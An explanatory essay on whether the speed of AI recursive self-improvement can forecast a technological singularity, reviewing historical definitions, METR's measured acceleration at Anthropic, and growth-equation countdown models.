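# Can the pace of AI self-improvement predict a technological singularity?

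## The argument from faster AI progress to a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too great for earlier expectations to hold. The term has several competing definitions. Most definitions involving artificial intelligence (AI) rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. The AI contribution can range from slight, with people doing nearly all the work, to total. Some measures of AI progress have sped up while AI systems have taken on more of AI research. Some researchers, executives and commentators conclude from this that a singularity is near, and some of them predict a date by extending the trend.

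### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician Irving John Good set out the mechanism in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

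The repetition that produces the explosion is only implicit in Good's text, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a first AI that builds a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research than the one before. This reasoning doesn't specify how long each round takes, so it gives no date. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

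Good's argument began from a machine that already outdoes people at everything. Today's systems are well short of that, and none can design and build its successor without significant human involvement, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). But they already do part of the work. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) complete nearly half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These agents are far more reliable at monitoring a training run than at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written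 code line by line, Der Spiegel (2026) reports, and people still choose the research goals.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the next step much as Good did. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he raises the prospect that each version of Claude could build the next one without human involvement.

### The argument and where the objections land

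The modern argument starts from measurements of AI progress. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded that the company had made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from this that, on a "naive extrapolation", full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier, a forecast that Salvaggio (2026) disputes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

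Written out in full, the reasoning from pace to date has four premises and a conclusion, which later objections treat as a fifth claim in its own right:

1. AI capability is rising faster than it did before.
2. AI's own contribution to AI research causes the faster rise.
3. The loop strengthens with each round, so that better systems speed up research by more than their predecessors did.
4. Nothing stops the loop before it reaches a singularity.
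5. Anyone who extends the trend can therefore read off the date.

Few people defend the whole argument without qualification. Mowshowitz himself allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear and that the laboratories could choose to stop. But each of these possibilities would undermine a different step in the argument, and a critic who refutes one step has usually not challenged the others.

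Doubts about premise 1 concern measurement. METR's estimate comes largely from benchmarks (sets of test tasks), and Salvaggio objects that these favour answers a program can check automatically. Developers train their models on that kind of task, so scores may improve faster than other abilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Most of these objections allow for some acceleration but make its size uncertain.

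Even if the acceleration is real, it could have causes other than the one in premise 2, such as more computing power, more staff or a new training method with a one-time benefit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this well. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by exactly how much.

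Measures of code output are also inconclusive. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all his models still imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

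Premise 3 concerns the strength of the feedback loop, which can be real and still fade. If 10 units of improvement enable AI to add 5 more, those 5 enable 2.5, and so on, the loop adds 10 units in total and dies out. If every 10 units enabled 12, each round would be larger than the last. Objectors argue that we are in the first case, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Salvaggio points to an experiment in which agents handled the engineering of research projects but failed to recognise when an approach had led nowhere. If that kind of judgement is what limits progress, faster coding strengthens the loop only a little.

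Even a loop that strengthens may be limited by a shortage of chips or data, a ceiling on what a given design can achieve, or a minimum time for each round. Ord considers the last of these especially likely. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the following 12 months but has no confidence in that conclusion. Even if METR is right, premise 4 has to hold until the singularity, however far off that is. People can also intervene. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

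Claim 5, the conclusion, could fail even if premises 1 to 4 were all true. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A singularity would then arrive on a date that nobody had predicted from the measurements. A trend can continue for a year or two whatever drives it, so a short extrapolation does not need premise 2. Extending the trend into ever faster growth does need premise 2, or some other reason for the pace to keep rising.

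### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

Premises 1 and 3 concern the shape of a curve. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, and superexponentially if that factor keeps rising. In the table, all three quantities start at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: multiply by 2 | Superexponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on |
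|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

The doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double, lengthens in the linear column from one year (1 to 2) to two years (2 to 4) and then four (4 to 8). It stays at one year in the exponential column. In the superexponential column it shrinks from 12 months in the first year to about 7.6 months in the second and 4.6 in the fifth. All three columns have the same figures for years 0 and 1, so an observer would need later data to tell them apart, and more of it if the data were noisy.

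Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a finite-time singularity, in which a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The values in the last column stay finite however many years are added. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be superexponential for ever, but the curve would never become vertical.

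METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A doubling time of *d* months is a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*, so METR's older estimate of a doubling every 7 months means time horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at a factor of about 10 a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. One such change could be the start of superexponential growth or a switch from one exponential to a steeper one. The post favours a third reading, in which the pace drops back in 2026 or 2027 as a one-time shift of spending towards reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) ends.

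The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts is accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. This growth looks superexponential because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year. If those rates held, the total's growth rate would level off at about 10-fold a year.

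Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" also depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players' strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord observes that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Possible, near or datable

Disputes about the singularity tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a singularity is possible, which depends on physical limits and on what a feedback loop could do in principle. The second is whether it is near, which depends on today's systems and the resources behind them. The third is whether extrapolation can predict its date, which depends on how well past data determine a future curve. A person may reasonably answer yes to the first, perhaps to the second and no to the third.

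Several commentators take rapid AI progress seriously without predicting a singularity. Naam expects incredibly rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion soon. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the singularity and thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic sketched three futures and judged the most likely to be one in which AI-aided engineering keeps accelerating while people remain in control of research. Ord concludes that growth towards a finite-time singularity is harder to achieve than recent models imply. He also warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year. Much of what people fear or hope for from a singularity could therefore happen without one.

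### What would make a forecast useful

A dated forecast is useful if it defines the event, gives a range of dates narrow enough to act on, is more accurate than a simpler rule, and leaves enough time for someone to respond.

Much of the public discussion has trouble with the first test. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Elon Musk has made the same claim since January. It also notes that the industry has yet to achieve full RSI. A forecast of "a singularity in 2026" has therefore come true in Altman's sense of the word, but not yet if a singularity requires AI to build its successors with minimal human guidance. Forecasts are easier to score when they concern narrower events, such as OpenAI's judgment that its model GPT-6.2 Astra met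 the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In the second test, an event that was ten years away at the old pace of progress is five years away at twice that pace. But METR's uncertainty range for the current pace is about 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so the event could be 3.3 to 7.7 years away. Counting from November 2026, that puts it between early 2030 and mid-2034. These dates assume that the ten-year figure was right and that the pace now holds steady, and nobody knows whether either is true.

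The simpler rule in the third test might be that next year's progress will match this year's. Ord similarly argues that a model of explosive growth should fit some substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives such as exponentials. A good fit to past data is weak support, because a superexponential formula that includes the exponential as a special case has an extra number to adjust and can always fit the past at least as well. Only data from after the forecast can show whether the extra number makes the forecast more accurate.

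An accurate method can still give its warning too late. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date.

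## What would count as a singularity

A forecast of the singularity can be tested only if people agree on what would count as one. One objection to every proposed date is that the event is too vaguely defined to predict. The history of the word supports this objection. Writers have applied it to several different events since 1958, and in September 2026 two groups of specialists, whose lead authors had commented on each other's work, defined "intelligence explosion" in incompatible ways.

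A vague forecast can still be useful, as "heavy rain tomorrow" is even if nobody has settled how many millimetres count as heavy. How much the vagueness of "singularity" matters depends on how far apart the predicted dates are under its different meanings.

### From von Neumann to Chalmers

An early use of the word "singularity" appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines, a mechanism or a date, and his single sentence on the subject does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

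In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would cause a singularity by creating greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also suggested that a faster mind might not be enough, since he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

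Vinge also described an effect, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science fiction writers had already run into an opaque wall when they extrapolated carefully. It is consistent to predict roughly when foresight will fail without predicting what happens afterward. But the cause and the effect need separate tests. Observers could check whether a machine outthinks people, but whether foresight has failed depends on whose foresight they mean. Someone who expected little of AI will have to discard their models sooner than someone who expected a lot. Vinge did say what the world might look like without a singularity: hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

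The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more weight on what happens to people. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", ending in a merger of people with their technology. Kurzweil expected growth to look almost vertical before the middle of the century while remaining finite. History would appear to rupture, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview with tompeters.com, he also described the singularity as an event horizon that is hard to see beyond, which is closer to Vinge's meaning.

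It is hard to date the start of a transformation that takes decades. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that this one was already in its early stages, so on his definition it would be hard to refute Sam Altman's claim, 21 years later, to be living in the singularity. Kurzweil linked the coming explosive stage to the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend depends on how much of the curve is plotted. If you plot another ten years and rescale the graph to fit, the bend moves about ten years later.

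In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. His own "core" sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

The strict sense comes from arguments about computer speed. Suppose processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and AI designers run on the processors they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks speed and intelligence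 could still go far enough beyond human levels to make the name "singularity" reasonable.

The core sense allows very different timescales. Chalmers places superintelligence "soon after" slightly superhuman AI, and defines "soon after" as within decades. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* allows at most a decade for the whole change, and other writers mean months or days.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

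The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives a way to compare these versions, drawn from a 2012 volume of essays on the subject. In this analysis, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. A forecast that omits any of these three parts is hard to check.

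Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves, which is hard to measure. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument in terms of two abilities instead of intelligence. The first, such as programming, grows as systems use it to build their successors. The second, such as some kind of reasoning, is an ability people care about that rises along with the first. Which abilities would rise in this way is an open question, though Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

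Thorstad distinguishes absolute from relative growth rates. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms and a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Most authors who describe an intelligence explosion mean something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, which has a vertical asymptote.

Growth counts as a singularity only if it lasts long enough to produce the discontinuity. Advocates typically imagine machines that are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or, in Chalmers's comparison, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad considers the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he argues against it partly because good ideas become harder to find. But he criticizes a demanding version of the hypothesis, and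 he sets aside a variety of weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. A reader could therefore accept everything he says and still expect AI to double the speed of research.

Thorstad's growth-rate examples also show when vagueness matters. One person might announce a singularity when machine intelligence has doubled, another when it has grown a thousandfold, and a third only when it is infinite.

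| Growth path | Doubled | Thousandfold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 35 years | almost 350 years | never |
| Doubling every two years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| Hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom | 7.5 months | 17.9 months | 18 months |

In Bostrom's model, which Thorstad criticises, the thousandfold mark and infinity are about three days apart, and all three people make their announcements within a year of one another. With steady growth of 2 per cent, their announcements are centuries apart. A vague definition therefore matters little if the explosion is abrupt, because every definition gives nearly the same date. But whether it would be abrupt is part of what the two sides dispute, so a forecaster who relies on abruptness to excuse a loose definition has assumed a large part of the conclusion.

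### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Researchers also define the more technical term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI, co-wrote the second paper with others, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

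These are very different events. Chan and colleagues consider infinite progress in finite time impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. But they consider an intelligence explosion, as they define it, likely enough that governments should urgently prepare for it. Their warning therefore does not apply to the event defined in the other paper.

The infinite version has a precise boundary, but nobody could ever observe it. Progress that compresses "years into months" could be observed, but the phrase doesn't set a precise threshold. It could mean two years of progress in eleven months, a speed-up of about 2.2 times, or ten years in one month, a speed-up of 120 times. METR's estimate for Anthropic, two years of progress in one, is just below the low end of that range. Chan and colleagues clearly mean more than that, since they describe a qualitative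 shift from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years, and their worked example reaches a tenfold pace. They want governments to detect the onset of an explosion, but they acknowledge in a note that defining one precisely is tricky and leave that to future work. They suggest indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, but don't specify what level would signal an explosion.

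The two groups share a more modest concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues build their analysis around it, and Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. It is not sufficient because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the acceleration can stop sustaining itself later, when some input runs short. It is also hard to observe directly because AI companies keep adding staff and chips, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without those additions.

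### Five events that someone could date

Forecasters can reduce the vagueness by naming a narrower event. The table lists five candidates, roughly from least to most extreme, with an observation that would show whether each has happened.

| Event | What would settle it | Does it imply the next event? |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of AI research | A year's progress at the old pace takes six months, and comparisons with teams working without AI show that AI is the reason | No: people may still do essential parts of the work |
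| AI research is fully automated | A company's AI systems build a better successor with no human researchers, at no greater cost | No: skill at AI research may not carry over to other work |
| AI is superhuman at all digital work | AI beats leading experts in blind trials of whole projects, across a broad sample of computer-based jobs | No: physical experiments, supply chains and regulation may hold growth back |
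| Economic growth is explosive | World output grows faster than an agreed rate, say 30 per cent a year, for several years | No: growth at any steady rate stays finite |
| Some quantity reaches infinity | Nothing could, since every measurement is finite | Not applicable |

The first event may be close, or may already have happened at one company. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but not all, so AI alone has somewhat less than doubled the pace. METR could not run the comparison in the table, so its figure depends on how it modelled progress without AI.

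Full automation of R&D could mean that AI is able to do the work without people, or that it actually does so. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could pass that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because it is slow to change, and outsiders might see no sign that it had. To find out whether it had passed that point, the company would have to deliberately remove people from the work and compare the results.

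Automated AI research would not by itself show that AI can do everyone else's job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI systems to optimise AI research, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could improve rapidly without the broad ones. The reverse inference is stronger, because AI research is mostly digital and an AI that was superhuman at all digital work could do nearly all of it. Anyone who expects such an AI by 2030 should also expect the ability to automate AI research by then. Forecasts can be checked for consistency in this way, although the check doesn't show that any company would use the ability.

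The step from superhuman AI to explosive growth is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. The word "explosive" also doesn't specify a growth rate, so a definition has to set a threshold, such as 15 or 30 per cent a year. Output that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while output that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in about 2.6 years.

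A forecast that a quantity will become literally infinite can never come true. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026. An asymptote is better understood as a warning about the model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have tested the standard growth models against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

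None of the five exactly matches what the earlier writers meant by a singularity. Superhuman performance at digital work is the closest to what Vinge expected to cause one. Chalmers's superintelligence would be far more capable than that, and Kurzweil's transformation of human life would require people to change as well as machines.

### The "self" in self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" is also vague, and Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is. It could be one model that rewrites itself, a series of models in which each designs the next, or a company with all its staff and data centres. If it is a company, self-improvement is ordinary, since chip makers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. If it is a series of models working alone, no system available today qualifies.

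Salvaggio argues that AI self-improvement always improves something specific. Each loop relies on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement on a particular task, such as whether a piece of code works. A model can improve by this signal without being able to choose which problems deserve attention or notice when the signal has become misleading. Agents that are copies of the same model also lack variety. Salvaggio compares this kind of closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the feedback is only noise. He thinks variety could be automated, but that this is very different from having many agents work on tasks that a program can grade.

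Unlike the microphone in the analogy, AI research has experiments to correct it. As Chan and colleagues point out, agents can make a change and test whether the new system learns faster, and the result doesn't depend on what the agents expected. Experiments help less when the goal is in doubt, because someone still has to decide what "better" means.

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration partly answers Salvaggio's question by putting growth in staff and computing power outside the loop, but it doesn't specify who judges the results. Suppose AI systems write all the code and run all the experiments, while three people choose the tests that the next model must pass. Some would call this full automation, and others would say that the three people are doing the most important research. Anyone forecasting fully automated AI research has to specify in advance whether such a case would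 count.

### Forecasting milestones without the label

A forecaster could drop the word "singularity" and predict dated milestones instead. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast for 2030 does this. Salvaggio reports another from Patel, who said in November 2026 that AI was a couple of months away from matching the best humans at AI research. Believers and sceptics can put probabilities on such claims without agreeing about the singularity, then compare results. Milestones also avoid the need for a single scale of intelligence, because each can directly track a particular capacity, such as doing science or making weapons. Chalmers observes that people care about an explosion because of such capacities.

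The milestones still need tests, and convenient tests tend to be those a program can score. An AI might match the best researchers on every such test and still choose research directions badly. The forecast would then count as correct even though the AI lacked the ability that made the forecast interesting. A panel of experts could judge whole research projects instead, but its verdicts would be slower and easier to dispute.

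A list of milestones also omits the argument that connected the events. Under the singularity hypothesis, one development leads to another until history changes course. No event in the table guarantees the next, so a forecaster who dates four of them needs evidence for each step between them. And the list leaves out Thorstad's third part, the discontinuity, so a forecaster could get every date right and still be wrong about whether human affairs would continue in a recognisable form.

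Vinge's version also limits the milestones, because if foresight fails once machines are more intelligent than people, milestones can lead up to that point but not past it. Anyone who predicts explosive economic growth for five years after superhuman AI arrives, for example, is assuming that Vinge was wrong.

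## How a self-improvement loop produces a date

To get a date from a feedback loop, a modeller has to specify how much faster research goes when AI improves. Most recent work borrows this relationship from the economics of growth. A few lines of algebra then give the time until a singularity, but small changes to the assumptions can stretch that time from months to decades or remove the singularity from the forecast altogether.

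### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how technology advances in a whole economy. In Ord's notation, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In models of AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms meant that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, took 1/700 as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019. On that measure, *A* rose 700-fold. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

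The two exponents matter most. Doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ (lambda). In Ord's account of the equation, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With labour fixed, each doubling of *A* divides its proportional growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, that rate halves whenever *A* doubles, so *A* grows linearly, gaining the same amount every month.

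A fixed research staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth if β is above zero. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to exponential population growth, which technology had partly caused. That is also a feedback loop, but a slow one, because new researchers have to be born and educated.

### Letting AI supply the labour

Suppose that AI systems can do all of the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. If the AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to *A*, so *L* in the equation becomes *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Collecting the powers of *A* gives:

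dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

The new constant *c* combines δ and *k*. If the exponent 1+λ−β is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially. If the exponent is below 1, the growth rate falls over time, and if it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The threshold is r = 1 because each doubling of *A* doubles the labour that AI supplies, while keeping the growth rate steady requires labour to increase by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 0.8, steady growth requires about 2.4 times as much labour for each doubling of *A*, so growth slows. If r is 1.386, it requires only about 1.65 times as much, and the surplus labour speeds up the next doubling.

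Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while here it means the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6.

Much depends on the assumption that labour is proportional to *A*. This assumption is easiest to defend when *A* measures how efficiently a trained AI system runs. But existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train one, as Chan and colleagues point out, and more efficient training yields a more capable system instead of more copies of the old one. They keep labour proportional to *A* by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

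Cunningham and colleagues' method shows that the proportional assumption can determine whether growth accelerates or slows. They add up the strengths of the loops through which *A* affects its own growth. In Jones's equation these are the direct effect of past progress, with a strength of 1−β, and the effect through AI labour. The strength of the second is λ multiplied by the percentage increase in effective labour from a 1 per cent increase in *A*. The proportional assumption sets that percentage at 1. If λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the total is 1.39, and growth accelerates because the total is above 1. But if a 1 per cent increase in *A* raised effective labour by only 0.7 per cent, the total would be 0.97, and growth would slow.

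Ord adds that even if the equation is right, it describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. *A* can rise a thousandfold if a company runs a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, even if the copies never become more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

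### From the exponent to a date

When λ is greater than β, the difference between them, written ε (epsilon), is positive, and the proportional growth rate is c × A^ε. The time that *A* takes to rise by a small amount is that amount divided by the current speed, c × A^(1+ε). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity gives a finite total:

time to infinity = 1 / (ε × g)

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. The curve therefore has a finite-time singularity.

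Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work this out with Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39. They start with a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, which is ln(2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month. The time to infinity is then 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months.

Most of the growth in this model happens near the end, because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. By the halfway point, 8.3 months in, the growth rate has only doubled and *A* is about six times its starting level. After 15 months, the growth rate is ten times what it was at the start and *A* has risen about 370-fold. *A* then goes from that level to infinity in less than two months.

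The phrase "doubling every 4.5 months" is ambiguous because growth accelerates during the first doubling. A curve that starts at that rate doubles after 3.94 months. If the first doubling instead takes the full 4.5 months, Li and colleagues find that the singularity comes after 19.00 months. Chan and colleagues use this second reading, but they stop counting when growth is ten times as fast as today, after about 17 months.

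The date is far more sensitive to r. In the table, β is fixed at 1.01 and the initial growth rate at 0.154 a month.

| r | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 months |
| 1.386 | 16.65 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1 or less | never |

The wait for the singularity is proportional to 1/(r−1), so it doubles each time the distance between r and 1 halves. Even a small revision of r, from 1.1 to 1.05, delays the predicted date by more than five years. Published estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1.

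The λ of 1.40 is above the maximum of 1 in Ord's account, and it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the loop would produce no date.

The initial growth rate also affects the date, though less strongly. The 700-fold gain in the GPT-2 example equals one doubling every 8.9 months. A loop with r = 1.386 that started at that rate would take almost 33 months to reach infinity, about twice as long as one that started by doubling every 4.5 months.

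These countdowns start when AI can do all of the research, which has not happened yet. If that happened on 1 January 2028, the 16.65-month countdown would end in May 2029, and the countdown with r = 1.05 would end in September 2038. Predicting the date of a singularity therefore requires a forecast of full automation as well as a forecast of what follows it, and the equation helps only with the second. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not empirical forecasts of AI development.

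### Shrinking doublings

A forecaster can get a similar countdown without the research equation by assuming that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Suppose that each takes 10 per cent less. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The sum of this endless series is finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

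If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is the first doubling divided by 0.1, or ten times its length. If each took 5 per cent less, the total would be 20 times the first doubling, or 80 months. So whether the singularity comes in 40 months or 80 depends on whether the second doubling is about 12 days shorter than the first or about six.

The predicted date does not depend on how capable an AI system is at the start. If one system can handle one-minute tasks and another can handle eight-hour tasks, and both will take four months to double that length, their curves become infinite on the same day. The more capable system is no closer to the singularity because the calculation places the singularity at infinity, and every finite starting point is equally far from infinity.

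This is a simpler form of the research equation. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε at 0.39, each takes 76 per cent as long, which is how Chan and colleagues do their calculation. Doublings that shrink by 10 per cent correspond to an ε of 0.152, or an r of about 1.15 if β is 1.01. A forecaster who assumes a 10 per cent shrinkage is therefore also assuming something about returns to research.

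Ord credits a more extreme model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In this model, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. The intervals are the same as in Chalmers's processor example. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four.

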